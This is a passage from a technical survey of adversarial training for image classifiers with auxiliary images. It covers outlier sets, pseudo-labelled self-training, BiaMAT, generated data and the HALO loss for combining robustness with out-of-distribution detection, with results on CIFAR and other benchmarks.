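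| Ten ImageNet classes | Places365 | 82.4% | 59.9% | 56.2% |

Every source, even cartoons, raised accuracy under both attacks but lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 to 1.6 points. The fashion and VisDA-17 images helped least. Lee and colleagues suggest that non-robust features come from visually complex images, so plain pictures contain fewer of them. The VisDA-17 result fits this idea, but on CIFAR-10 the fashion images trail SVHN by only 0.4 points under PGD, a gap that could be noise.

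Both attacks are weaker than AutoAttack, and PGD in particular exaggerates the differences between sources. Tiny Images beat SVHN by 3.8 points under PGD-20 but by only 0.4 under the CW attack.

In *Inducing Data Amplification Using Auxiliary Datasets in Adversarial Training*, Lee and Lee (2022), two members of the same group, later tested four outlier sources under AutoAttack. They trained a wide 28-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 128 labelled images and 128 attacked outliers in each batch. Robust accuracy was 48.5% both without outliers and with SVHN, so the SVHN gain disappeared. It was 49.2% with Places365, 49.8% with ImageNet and 49.9% with CIFAR-100. In a closely related experiment with Places365, accuracy rose by 6.1 points under 100-step PGD but by only 1.0 under AutoAttack. Anyone choosing an outlier source should therefore compare the candidates under AutoAttack.

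CIFAR-100 shares no classes with CIFAR-10, but both datasets come from Tiny Images, so their pictures have a similar style. The best outliers may be different objects photographed in the same way. Results from training without attacks also support this. When Lee and colleagues trained on only 2,500 labelled CIFAR-10 images, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 68.6% with SVHN as the outliers, 70.1% with the Simpsons and 72.5% with Tiny Images. When they used the full training set, only Tiny Images still helped.

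RATIO's small gain on SVHN also fits this pattern. Augustin and colleagues attribute the small gain to outliers that are too easy to tell from house numbers. They cite ACET, which attacks only the outliers, as evidence. Its clean accuracy was higher than an ordinary network's on SVHN (97.8% against 97.3%) but lower on CIFAR-10 (94.1% against 96.2%), so the outlier task apparently competed with classification only on CIFAR-10. This evidence is indirect, because the CIFAR-10 comparison also involved networks of different depths.

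How similar the auxiliary images look to the target images is only a rough guide to how well they will work. For the classifier of ten dog breeds, auxiliary images from Places365 worked slightly better than those from the other ImageNet classes, with accuracy of 22.6% against 22.1% under PGD-20 and 50.5% against 48.2% on clean images. ImageNet contains many other dog breeds, which may be too similar to the ten in question. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict how well a pair of datasets will work before training on it.

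Adding a second auxiliary dataset can lower robust accuracy. Lee and Lee reached 50.8% with ImageNet alone, but 49.6% with ImageNet and Places365 together. Adding SVHN to CIFAR-100 also lowered robust accuracy slightly, from 50.1% to 49.9%. Lee and Lee suggest that with small batches, the quality of the images in each batch matters more than the total amount of information in the dataset.

### Keeping the classes out of the outlier set

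Even if close outliers work best, choosing the images that most resemble the training set risks contamination, in which the outlier set includes pictures of the classifier's own classes. A picture of a truck with a uniform label trains the network to be unsure about trucks, and attacking that picture during training strengthens the effect. Even a 1% contamination rate in a set of a million outliers would mean 10,000 images of CIFAR-10 classes, a fifth as many as in the CIFAR-10 training set.

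Lee and Lee measured the harm most clearly. They ranked ImageNet pictures by how confidently a CIFAR-10 classifier assigned them to one of its classes and took the top 10,000 for each class. Many of these 100,000 pictures presumably show airplanes, dogs or trucks. When Lee and Lee used them as outliers with uniform labels, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 51.5%. They describe this as a deterioration, presumably from the 53.9% that their TRADES network reached without extra images, which would be a loss of 2.4 points.

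The full ImageNet dataset also includes dogs, birds, ships and trucks, but training on it with uniform labels still raised robust accuracy from 48.5% to 49.8%. Moderate contamination may therefore reduce the gain without reversing it. This comparison is rough because the two experiments appear to use different forms of adversarial training.

For CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues built their outlier set in three steps:

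1. They drew a million random pictures from Tiny Images whose search keywords did not appear in CIFAR-10.
2. They trained a classifier with eleven outputs, ten for the CIFAR-10 classes and one for these pictures.
3. They ran this classifier on the whole collection and kept the million images with the highest confidence in the eleventh class.

This filter should remove most pictures of the ten classes, because it keeps only about one image in eighty. But it also favours the images that are easiest to recognise as outliers, and easy outliers are the suspected reason for RATIO's small gain on SVHN. ATOM, which adds an extra class for outliers, instead favours images that the current model scores as least like outliers. This gives harder examples but raises the chance of picking mislabelled trucks. One could first remove likely class images and then choose hard examples from the rest, though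 no experiment here measures robust accuracy with that combination.

A labelled source such as ImageNet or Open Images makes filtering easier, because researchers can drop every picture whose label overlaps with the classifier's classes. A street scene labelled "building" may still contain a truck, so it helps to check the outliers that an existing classifier scores as most similar to its training data before training on them.

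The original Tiny Images experiments are also hard to repeat exactly. The collection's creators withdrew it in 2020 after other researchers pointed out offensive labels and pictures in it. Hendrycks and colleagues now offer a cleaned subset of 300,000 images, from which they removed pictures of the CIFAR classes. Other studies have switched to different sources, such as TIN-597. A new result with one of these sets is not a strict replication of OAT or RATIO, because the outliers are part of the method.

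### Pseudo-labels for pictures of the same classes

An image that would contaminate an outlier set can be useful with a class label. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, call their version of this approach robust self-training. They train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, use it to assign a pseudo-label $\tilde y_j$ to each unlabelled image $\tilde x_j$, and then train a new network on both sets:

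$$\min_\theta \; \sum_i L_{\text{robust}}(\theta, x_i, y_i) + w \sum_j L_{\text{robust}}(\theta, \tilde x_j, \tilde y_j).$$

The robust loss is the TRADES loss, and $w$ sets the weight of the unlabelled images. The first network doesn't need to be robust because it only labels clean images, which ordinary classifiers do well.

For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues selected 500,000 pictures from Tiny Images. The network they trained adversarially with these pictures had 62.5% accuracy under their strongest PGD attack and 89.7% clean accuracy, compared with 55.4% and 84.9% for the published TRADES network. AutoAttack later reduced its robust accuracy to 59.5%. Ordinary self-training on the same pictures gave 96.4% clean accuracy but no robustness, so the gain in robustness requires adversarial training as well as the pictures.

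Pictures from the same collection help much less when used as outliers. When Lee and colleagues added them to TRADES with uniform labels, AutoAttack accuracy rose by about two points. The networks and training recipes differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest trying self-training first when more pictures of the ordinary classes are available.

The benefit comes mostly from the images, and correct labels add little. SVHN has 531,000 extra training images with known labels. Carmon and colleagues replaced those labels with pseudo-labels, which raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points over training on the 73,000 standard images alone. Restoring the true labels added at most one more point.

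Their theory explains why labels matter so little. They use the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, again in $d$ dimensions. Suppose $n_0$ labelled examples are enough to train a classifier that does better than chance on clean data. A robust classifier needs roughly $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ times as many examples, but the additional ones can be unlabelled. The first classifier assigns them pseudo-labels, most of which are correct even though it makes many mistakes. Averaging enough examples cancels the noise and leaves the true difference between the classes. In the proof, it is sufficient for about 58% of the pseudo-labels to be correct.

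*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) independently reached similar conclusions. It compared two losses on unlabelled images, one using fixed pseudo-labels, as in robust self-training, and the other a stability penalty that needs no labels, like the one in TRADES. With 4,000 labelled and 32,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, a combination of the two reached 54.1% accuracy under a 20-step attack. Training on true labels for all 36,000 images gave 55.5%, and the best method without the unlabelled images gave 32.5%.

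The stability loss alone improved on that baseline by 12.9 points. This supports Augustin and colleagues' view that constant predictions around extra images can improve robustness. But Uesato and colleagues measured this gain on unlabelled pictures of the ordinary classes, so it doesn't show how much a stability loss would help on outliers.

When Uesato and colleagues changed half of the pseudo-labels to random wrong classes, robust accuracy fell by less than 10 points and was still 8.0 points above the best baseline without unlabelled data. A weak classifier's mistakes, which tend to be systematic, had little effect up to an error rate of 23%. Training without attacks was much more sensitive to these systematic errors, losing about 0.8 points of accuracy for every additional point of label error. They think wrongly labelled images still help the network learn to give stable predictions.

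### How irrelevant images affect self-training

Wrong labels on pictures of the right classes do limited harm, but pictures of other things can do more. Uesato and colleagues tested this by taking larger and larger sets from Tiny Images. They searched for the names of the CIFAR-10 classes, ranked the results by a classifier's confidence and kept the top 10,000, 20,000 or 50,000 for each class. They used MultiTargeted, a strong attack that tries to push an image into each wrong class in turn:

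| Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (TRADES) | 84.9% | 52.6% |
| 100,000 | 86.0% | 52.6% |
| 200,000 | 85.9% | 53.4% |
| 500,000 | 78.3% | 49.0% |

The largest set lowered both accuracies well below those of TRADES. Uesato and colleagues attribute this to its many outliers, each of which was given one of the ten class labels. The networks in this table have 34 layers. A 106-layer network trained on the 200,000-image set reached 56.3%, so limited capacity had also reduced the gain from useful images.

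Carmon and colleagues also used 500,000 pictures from Tiny Images but saw a large gain. Their filter had an eleventh class for irrelevant pictures, like the one Lee and colleagues later used to find outliers. Uesato and colleagues used a filter that could choose only among the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and such a network can be confident about a picture that belongs to none of them. This may explain the different results, although the two groups also used different losses.

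Later results from Lee and Lee also support stricter selection. They gave pseudo-labels to the ImageNet pictures closest to the CIFAR-10 classes. Robust accuracy was 55.6% with the top 500,000, 56.3% with the top 250,000 and 56.6% with the top 100,000. The same 100,000 pictures gave only 51.5% with uniform labels, so the choice of label made a difference of about five points.

To calculate the effect of irrelevant images in the Gaussian model, Carmon and colleagues assume that only a fraction $\alpha$ of the unlabelled examples carries any information about the classes and that the rest is noise. The useful signal in a sum over all examples then shrinks in proportion to $\alpha$, so the learner needs $1/\alpha^2$ times as many examples in total to reach the same signal-to-noise ratio. It needs four times as many if half of them are relevant, and a hundred times as many if a tenth are. Irrelevant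 examples only slow learning in this model, but irrelevant photographs can make a network worse than it would be without them, as in the fall to 49.0%.

### Shifted versions of the same classes

Auxiliary images can also show the right classes but come from a different source, which places them between new images from the original source and images of unrelated things. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data*, studied when such images help. "Out-of-domain" here mainly means a change in appearance, such as different lighting or backgrounds, rather than outliers. The method uses pseudo-labels instead of uniform ones.

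Their theory describes the images by features. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be the average features of the two classes in the original domain, and $\tilde\mu_1$ and $\tilde\mu_2$ those in the shifted one. The measure of the shift is

$$d_\nu = \max\left\{\frac{\|\tilde\mu_1-\mu_1\|}{\|\tilde\mu_1-\tilde\mu_2\|},\; \frac{\|\tilde\mu_2-\mu_2\|}{\|\tilde\mu_1-\tilde\mu_2\|}\right\}.$$

The quantity $d_\nu$ measures how far each class has moved relative to the distance between the classes after the shift. If the shifted classes are 10 units apart and each has moved by 2, then $d_\nu = 0.2$.

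When $d_\nu$ is below a small constant (at most 1/4), shifted images can replace most of the labelled ones. A fixed number of labelled examples and roughly $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}\,\log d$ unlabelled ones are enough for a robust error of at most 1%. Apart from logarithmic factors, this number of unlabelled examples matches the number of labelled examples that any method needs without unlabelled data.

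Once $d_\nu$ reaches 1/2, self-training on some shifted domains gives a robust error of at least 49%, barely better than guessing. The classifier can then separate the two shifted groups along a direction that is only weakly related to the original classes. This is a worst case, so a large shift doesn't always do this much damage. Measuring $d_\nu$ also requires the class averages in both domains, so one needs at least some labelled images from the new source.

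Deng and colleagues also give an example in which shifted data beat in-domain data. In the original domain, every feature has an average of $2\epsilon$ for one class and $-2\epsilon$ for the other. In the shifted domain, the averages are $\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker with radius $\epsilon$ can move every feature towards the wrong class by $\epsilon$, which changes an average of $2\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$. The shifted examples therefore have the same averages as attacked examples from the original domain. Deng and colleagues prove that, in the limit of many features and many unlabelled examples, the classifier trained on shifted data has a robust error no higher than the one trained on the same amount of in-domain data. They interpret the shift as a form of regularisation.

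This example is weak support for choosing shifted images on purpose. The theorem does not give the size of the advantage. The two classes also differ in the same direction in both domains, so the same linear classifier would be ideal for either. In practice, the result means that one needn't reject a cheap source just because its images look somewhat different.

Another of their results is closer to the shared-feature idea behind outlier terms. Suppose the two domains differ greatly, but the same $m$ out of $d$ features distinguish the classes in both. Cats and dogs, for example, both vary in their eyes and ears. One can then use the unlabelled images only to identify these features, discard the others and train on the labelled images. The required number of labelled examples falls from about $\sqrt{d}$ to about $\sqrt{m}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. If 100 of 3,072 features matter, it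 falls from about 55 to 10, multiplied by constants that the theorem does not give. An outlier term, by contrast, is supposed to suppress misleading features that the datasets share.

Deng and colleagues built Cheap-10, a set of about 470,000 pictures that they collected within hours by entering words related to the CIFAR-10 classes into an image search engine. A CIFAR-10 classifier's predictions matched the search labels for 68% of them. Self-training with these pictures raised accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack from 48.4% to 58.8% and clean accuracy from 86.1% to 87.8%. On CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes, robust accuracy rose from 54.9% to 57.5%. The gain may be smaller because CINIC-10's training set is larger, with about 260,000 images.

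Adding more random noise to the extra SVHN images before self-training reduced the gain in robust accuracy but did not eliminate it at the levels tested. So the images become gradually less useful as their appearance shifts, at least when they still show the right classes.

### Letting auxiliary images keep their own labels

Many public datasets have labels, but not for the classes of interest. Lee and Lee propose biased multi-domain adversarial training (BiaMAT), which uses these labels where they seem helpful and the uniform label elsewhere. The network has a shared feature extractor and two output layers. For example, the primary output could predict the ten CIFAR-10 classes and the auxiliary output the thousand ImageNet classes. "Biased" refers to a weight that can favour the primary task.

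Training starts with five epochs on the primary dataset alone. The method then sets a confidence threshold equal to a fraction $\pi$ of the network's average top probability on a batch of primary images. If that average is 0.60 and $\pi$ is 0.55, the threshold is 0.33. From then on, the method sorts each auxiliary image by the top probability that the primary output gives it:

- Below the threshold, the image receives the uniform label over the primary classes, exactly as in OAT.
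- At or above the threshold, the image keeps its own label, and the auxiliary output learns to predict it.

Both groups are attacked before the update. The reasoning for labeling them differently is that a familiar-looking image probably shares robust features with the primary classes, so learning to classify it should improve those features. An unfamiliar image may share only non-robust features, which the uniform label suppresses. Training the network to classify such an image could make it learn many features that are useless for the primary task, an effect known as negative transfer.

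Lee and Lee tested this reasoning by treating every auxiliary image the same way, then compared the results with BiaMAT and pseudo-labels. The table gives the change in AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percentage points. The PGD columns are relative to PGD training without extra images (48.53%), and the TRADES columns are relative to TRADES (53.93%).

| Auxiliary images | Uniform label, PGD | Own labels, PGD | BiaMAT, PGD | Pseudo-labels, TRADES | BiaMAT, TRADES |
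|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.00 | −1.09 | +0.08 | not tested | +0.01 |
| CIFAR-100 | +1.36 | −0.05 | +1.55 | −3.12 | +1.55 |
| Places365 | +0.71 | +0.35 | +0.95 | −1.12 | +1.31 |
| ImageNet | +1.28 | +1.80 | +2.25 | −0.14 | +2.71 |

Uniform labels worked better than the images' own labels on the three datasets that have little in common with CIFAR-10, but worse on ImageNet. Pseudo-labeling a whole dataset always did harm, most of all on CIFAR-100, where every image got the label of a class it does not show. Some of the differences are only a few tenths of a point, and Lee and Lee do not report repeated runs for them.

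BiaMAT had the highest score in every row, but it beat the uniform label by only 0.1 to 0.2 points on the three less related datasets. Its added complexity is mainly useful when a dataset mixes related and unrelated images. BiaMAT also helped on other primary datasets. With ImageNet as the auxiliary set, robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 24.1% to 27.7% with PGD training and from 28.8% to 31.9% with TRADES. Clean accuracy also rose, by 1.5 and 3.8 points respectively.

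The confidence threshold separated the images roughly as intended. When CIFAR-10 was the primary dataset, about a third of ImageNet images passed it. On average, 85% of images passed in classes that show airplanes, 50% in classes that show cats, and 29% in classes unrelated to CIFAR-10. Some unrelated classes still had high pass rates, such as grey whales at 75%, perhaps because whales and ships both appear against the sea. An ordinary outlier set would treat such images as correct outliers, even though the network partly mistakes them for a CIFAR-10 class.

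The choice of $\pi$ matters more with TRADES than with PGD training. With TRADES, robust accuracy using ImageNet was 56.6% at $\pi = 0.50$ but only 54.0% at 0.70, almost the same as without extra images. A higher threshold gives more images the uniform label, so the drop may have come from putting uniform labels on pictures of the ordinary classes. With PGD training, accuracy stayed between 49.9% and 50.8% over the same range.

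Lee and Lee's conclusion that BiaMAT improves robust features is less certain. They used each trained network to make a set of images containing only the features that the network relies on, then trained new networks on those images without attacks. Under a single-step attack, the new networks' accuracy was 31.8% with images from the BiaMAT network and 30.8% with images from the baseline. The standard deviation over five runs was about 1.1 points, so this difference is weak evidence.

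The method also takes more computing time. On one graphics processor, PGD training on the CIFAR datasets took 34 hours without auxiliary images and 56.5 hours with BiaMAT. With TRADES, the time rose from 52 to 103 hours. The sorting takes little time, and nearly all of the increase comes from attacking and training on a second set of images.

### Outliers on top of pseudo-labelled images

A single training run can use both self-training and outlier terms. Lee and colleagues tested this combination in two experiments, keeping the total batch size fixed in each. In the first, the baseline used PGD training with 64 CIFAR-10 images and 64 pseudo-labelled images per batch. For the combined method, they replaced half the pseudo-labelled images with outliers and weighted all three losses equally. Robust accuracy under 100-step PGD was higher with the outliers, even when the pool of pseudo-labelled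 images was large.

The second experiment used the full robust self-training recipe of Carmon and colleagues, with outliers replacing a quarter of each batch. The gain held under several PGD attacks and AutoAttack. Lee and colleagues plot both results but don't give exact figures.

In training without attacks, adding outliers to pseudo-labelled images raised accuracy slightly, from 95.28% to 95.53% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.24% to 77.36% on CIFAR-100, averaged over five runs.

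Combining pseudo-labels with uniform labels avoids wasting images. A filter with an extra class already separates images that resemble the ordinary classes from those that do not. The first group can receive pseudo-labels and the second uniform labels, which also keeps the second group from being used in self-training with false class labels. Ambiguous images are probably best left out, since either kind of label could be wrong for them.

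### Generated images and the strongest current models

The most successful source of extra images is now a generative model trained on the original dataset. It can produce millions of new images of the dataset's own classes, so researchers don't need to search the web for them. Lee and Lee compared BiaMAT with a 2021 method of this kind by Gowal and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, generated images raised AutoAttack accuracy over TRADES by 3.7 points, compared with 2.7 for BiaMAT with ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, BiaMAT had the larger gain, at 3.1 points compared with 1.1 for generated images.

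Lee and Lee attribute the weaker CIFAR-100 result to the generator and the classifier that labels its images. Both learn only from the original training set, and CIFAR-100 has just 500 training images per class. Real auxiliary images add information from outside that set. BiaMAT also raised clean accuracy on both datasets, while the generated images lowered it slightly.

Outliers and generated images can complement each other. With a smaller network on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 51.5% with BiaMAT, 52.7% with generated images and 53.2% with both. The half-point gain over generated images alone is the closest available evidence on whether outliers still help a modern training recipe. However, BiaMAT gives some auxiliary images their own labels, so the gain may not come from the uniform label.

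Since then, generated data have improved along with generative models, and networks have grown. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a page that tracks benchmark results, lists 66.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a 70-layer network from 2021, and 70.7% and 71.1% for two networks of the same size from 2023. The top result on RobustBench is 73.7%. All these figures are for an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255. Robust self-training with real pictures reached 59.5% in 2019.

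The published recipes behind these networks train on real and generated images of the ordinary classes, and none adds an outlier term. No one has published a matched test of outliers at that scale, so they might still help. But an engineer who only wants higher robust accuracy has much stronger evidence for trying generated or pseudo-labelled images of the ordinary classes first. Outliers are more attractive when such images are hard to obtain, or when the classifier also has to recognise unfamiliar inputs.

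## Setting the outlier weight when detection is also an aim

A classifier in a car may have to read traffic signs and also recognise when an object is not a sign. Chen and colleagues describe how an attacker could exploit such a system. A small perturbation to a picture of a mailbox can make the detector accept it as familiar, and the classifier may then report a stop sign. A perturbation to a real stop sign can make the detector reject it. The attacker can also ignore the detector and make the classifier misread a sign. Karunanayake and colleagues give similar cases in fraud detection and malware filtering, where attackers both disguise known threats and invent new ones. They argue that a single defence against both problems is easier to maintain than two and takes less computation.

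A classifier that is robust to attacks can still be poor at detecting outliers under attack. Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained networks on German traffic signs and used photographs of textures as test outliers. With TRADES alone, AUROC was 93.8% on clean images but 59.5% when attacks altered both the signs and the textures. With HALO, which also trains on outliers, the figures were 99.8% and 94.3%.

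The need for detection changes which outlier weight is best. A weight that leaves robust accuracy unchanged wastes computation if accuracy is the only aim, but it may be well worth using if the system must also flag outliers. In that case, even a small loss of accuracy may be acceptable.

### The HALO loss and its four weights

HALO adds its outlier loss to a modified form of TRADES:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathrm{CE}(f(x),y) + \beta_1 \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),f(x+\delta)\big) + \gamma\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x+2\delta),\tilde y\big)\Big]$$
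$$+\;\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x'),u\big) + \beta_2 \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x'),f(x'+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

The outlier weight is $\eta$, which corresponds to $\lambda$ in the other methods. The weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ scale the stability penalties on in-distribution images and outliers, respectively, and $\gamma$ scales the helper term. In the helper term, $\delta$ is the perturbation that the attack found for $x$, and $\tilde y$ is the class that an ordinary, non-robust network gives to $x+\delta$.

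The margin-reducing loss mentioned earlier comes from helper-based adversarial training (HAT), a method by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli. Suppose an attack changes each pixel of a truck image by up to 8/255 to move the prediction towards "automobile". The helper image contains twice that perturbation, so its pixels can differ from the original by up to 16/255. If the ordinary network classifies the singly perturbed image as an automobile, the robust network is trained to classify the helper image as an automobile too. The stability penalty still favours a constant prediction within 8/255. Together, the two terms encourage a decision boundary just outside the 8/255 limit instead of much further away.

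The default settings are $\eta = 2$, $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = 3$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. Because $\eta$ multiplies the whole outlier loss, the actual coefficients are:

| Term | Coefficient at the default settings |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on clean in-distribution images | 1 |
| Stability on in-distribution images | 3 |
| Helper term | 0.5 |
| Uniformity on clean outliers | 2 |
| Stability on outliers | 6 |

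Doubling $\eta$ therefore doubles both the stability penalty on outliers and the pressure towards uniform predictions. Raising $\eta$ without changing the stability penalty requires lowering $\beta_2$ in proportion. HALO's $\eta = 2$ is also not directly comparable to ALOE's weight of 0.5, because ALOE's outlier loss is a single cross-entropy term.

### Matched runs with and without outliers

Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, and took their training outliers from TIN-597. They ran each setting three times. Four pairs of settings differ only in whether they include the outlier loss. The table gives the averages, first without outliers and then with them at $\eta = 2$:

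| Dataset and base method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | AUROC, clean | AUROC, both sides attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, TRADES (β = 6) | 80.57% → 83.40% | 47.98% → 47.10% | 71.9% → 90.2% | 46.3% → 58.8% |
| CIFAR-10, HAT (β = 3, γ = 0.5) | 83.64% → 84.22% | 47.62% → 47.55% | 76.3% → 92.0% | 43.7% → 60.4% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES (β = 3) | 57.99% → 60.44% | 22.80% → 22.88% | 69.5% → 77.2% | 30.0% → 26.7% |
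| CIFAR-100, HAT (β = 2.5, γ = 0.2) | 58.29% → 60.54% | 23.25% → 22.78% | 69.7% → 77.2% | 29.2% → 30.1% |

The AUROC figures are averages over six outlier datasets for CIFAR-10 and five for CIFAR-100. "Both sides attacked" means that an attack makes ordinary images look unfamiliar and outliers look familiar.

On CIFAR-10, adding outliers to TRADES raised clean accuracy by 2.8 points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.9. Variation between runs would not easily explain either change. This trade-off also looks better than the one from lowering β. In Zhang and colleagues' TRADES results, lowering β from 5 to 2 raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered robust accuracy by 2.4, although they used a different attack.

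With the helper term and no outliers, HAT had 0.2 points more clean accuracy and 0.5 points more robust accuracy than TRADES with outliers, although it also used a smaller β. Adding outliers to HAT changed clean accuracy by 0.6 points and robust accuracy by 0.1 points, which could both be noise. There is therefore little reason to add them for CIFAR-10 accuracy alone, but a strong reason if detection is also needed, because AUROC rose by about 16 points on both clean and attacked images.

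On CIFAR-100, training with outliers raised clean accuracy by more than two points with or without the helper term, while robust accuracy barely changed. Detection AUROC rose by more than 7 points on clean images but improved less under attack. Under attacks on one side only, it rose by about 4 to 5 points with the helper term, to 52.0%, and by 2 points or less without it. Under attacks on both sides, it stayed far below chance, and the outlier loss lowered it when used without the helper term.

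Lyons Keenan and colleagues wanted to compare detection fairly, so they chose settings that gave the models similar robust accuracy, about 47.6% on CIFAR-10. This choice makes the small changes in robust accuracy less informative, because a setting at which outliers changed it greatly would not have suited the comparison.

They also describe the CIFAR-100 attack in two ways. In the results caption, they say that the classification attacks used AutoAttack. In the accompanying text, they say that the ablation used a test that needs less compute, which runs one of AutoAttack's gradient attacks on 2,000 images and gives robust accuracies about one point higher. Either way, they apparently used the same test for all the models, so the doubt affects the absolute accuracies more than the differences between models.

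### Raising the outlier weight

Lyons Keenan and colleagues also varied $\eta$ on CIFAR-10 with β fixed at 3 and γ at 0.5. A larger $\eta$ improved AUROC on clean images and under every kind of attack, but slightly lowered clean and robust accuracy. The trends on CIFAR-100 were mostly similar.

This is compatible with the ablation, in which the outlier loss raised clean accuracy, because the ablation compares no outlier loss with $\eta = 2$, while the sweep shows what happens as the weight grows. For example, if clean accuracy were 83.6% at $\eta = 0$, 84.6% at 0.5, 84.2% at 2 and 83.8% at 4 (invented values), the ablation would show a gain and a sweep over the positive weights would show a steady loss. A small amount of outlier training might limit overfitting, while a larger amount competes with classification.

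A simpler explanation is that the true curve may be almost flat at small weights when the helper term is included. The clear gain on CIFAR-10 came from TRADES without the helper term, whereas the sweep included it. With the term included, the ablation found a gain of only 0.6 points. More runs at small positive weights would distinguish these explanations.

The weight β had a larger effect on the balance between clean and robust accuracy, as in ordinary TRADES. Raising β from 3 to 6 improved detection AUROC when both sides were under attack but lowered it when only one was. Lyons Keenan and colleagues attribute the lower scores to weaker detection on clean images.

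Setting $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ separately made little difference. The best pair for attacks on in-distribution images was $\beta_1 = 3$ and $\beta_2 = 2$, which raised average AUROC from 77.6% with the default of 3 for both to 78.0%. The best pair for attacks on outliers was $\beta_1 = 2$ and $\beta_2 = 5$, which raised it from 80.1% to 80.7%. More extreme values made detection worse. These comparisons cover only detection, and a lower $\beta_1$ could easily reduce robust accuracy on the ordinary classes, so it makes sense to tune $\eta$ and a shared $\beta$ before trying separate values.

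### A helper term for outliers

Since the helper term improved results on in-distribution images, Lyons Keenan and colleagues tried a similar term on outliers:

$$\eta\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x'+2\delta),\,f_{\text{std}}(x'+\delta)\big),$$

where $f_{\text{std}}$ is the ordinary network. It failed. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy dropped from 47.55% to 42.84%, clean accuracy dropped from 84.22% to 83.85%, and AUROC with both sides under attack dropped from 60.4% to 51.1%. On CIFAR-100, the term raised clean accuracy by 1.6 points but lowered robust accuracy by 1.3.

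They suggest that training outliers differ from test outliers more than training images differ from test images of the same classes. Reducing the margin around the training outliers could therefore make the detector generalise less well. This could explain the worse detection, but not why robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by almost five points.

The target itself may explain that loss. The ordinary network can be confident about an attacked outlier because it responds to non-robust features. Training the robust network to copy that response would encourage reliance on the same features, which an outlier term should discourage. The experiment did not test this explanation, but it shows that a term can harm robust accuracy even when $\eta$ and β stay fixed.

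### What other detectors report about accuracy

ALOE provides the comparison that was missing from the RATIO and OAT experiments: adversarial training without outliers, with clean outliers and with attacked outliers. Chen and colleagues used a DenseNet and took their outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack at radius 1/255:

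| Dataset | No outliers | Clean outliers (AOE) | Attacked outliers (ALOE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | 99.23% / 97.13% | 98.82% / 94.14% | 98.91% / 94.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.97% / 84.81% | 93.35% / 78.60% | 93.89% / 84.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.58% / 54.58% | 72.56% / 52.96% | 71.62% / 55.97% |

Clean outliers lowered robust accuracy on all three datasets, by 6.2 points on CIFAR-10. Attacking the outliers recovered most of the loss on CIFAR-10 and turned the loss on CIFAR-100 into a gain of 1.4 points, but made little difference on traffic signs. One possible reason is that a network can recognise clean outliers by fragile features, so the uniform label alone may encourage it to use those features. Attacking the outliers makes those features less useful.

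This is the best available evidence that attacking the outliers protects robust accuracy, but it is limited because each figure comes from one training run and the radius is only an eighth of the usual 8/255. Chen and colleagues describe ALOE as improving robustness, but they compare it with an ordinary network with no adversarial training. ALOE had lower robust accuracy than adversarial training without outliers on two of the three datasets.

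Chen and colleagues say that ATOM preserves classification performance on in-distribution data. Their main experiments measure only detection, and the attacks alter only outliers, so these experiments give no evidence about robust accuracy on the ordinary classes.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues report that their adversarially trained discriminator (ATD) had a classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 62.2% when the attack targeted the classifier and 84.7% when it targeted the detector. But ATD takes its features from a robust classifier trained beforehand, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues point out that this classifier had learned from additional pseudo-labelled images. The 62.2% therefore measures that classifier and not the effect of outliers. A comparison of robust accuracy would have been most useful for AOE and ALOE, which Azizmalayeri and colleagues also trained at radius 8/255, but they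 report only detection for both.

ATD doesn't require choosing an outlier weight for the classifier, but it detects outliers somewhat less well than HALO. When Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained ATD without additional pseudo-labelled images, HALO had a higher AUROC on five of the six outlier datasets. With house numbers as outliers, for example, HALO's AUROC on clean images was 94.6% and ATD's was 86.6%. When both methods used the additional images, HALO still did better in most tests, but the gap was smaller.

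Open-set adversarial defence (OSAD) uses no outlier images. The network in *Open-set Adversarial Defense with Clean-Adversarial Mutual Learning* (2022) adds layers that filter its features, and learns to reconstruct clean images and recognise rotations. A second network trained on clean images guides its predictions. Under a five-step PGD attack, accuracy on the known classes rose from 72.5% with plain adversarial training to 76.3% on six CIFAR-10 classes, and from 33.3% to 38.4% on 100 ImageNet classes. Azizmalayeri and colleagues later measured 41.9% for OSAD on CIFAR-10 under their own attack on the classifier.

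OSAD's single-step results are not a reliable measure of robustness. On 20 TinyImageNet classes, OSAD classified 81.2% of attacked images correctly, while an ordinary network classified 56.8% of clean images correctly. The attack used the correct label to compute each perturbation, so OSAD's network may have learned to infer the label from the perturbation.

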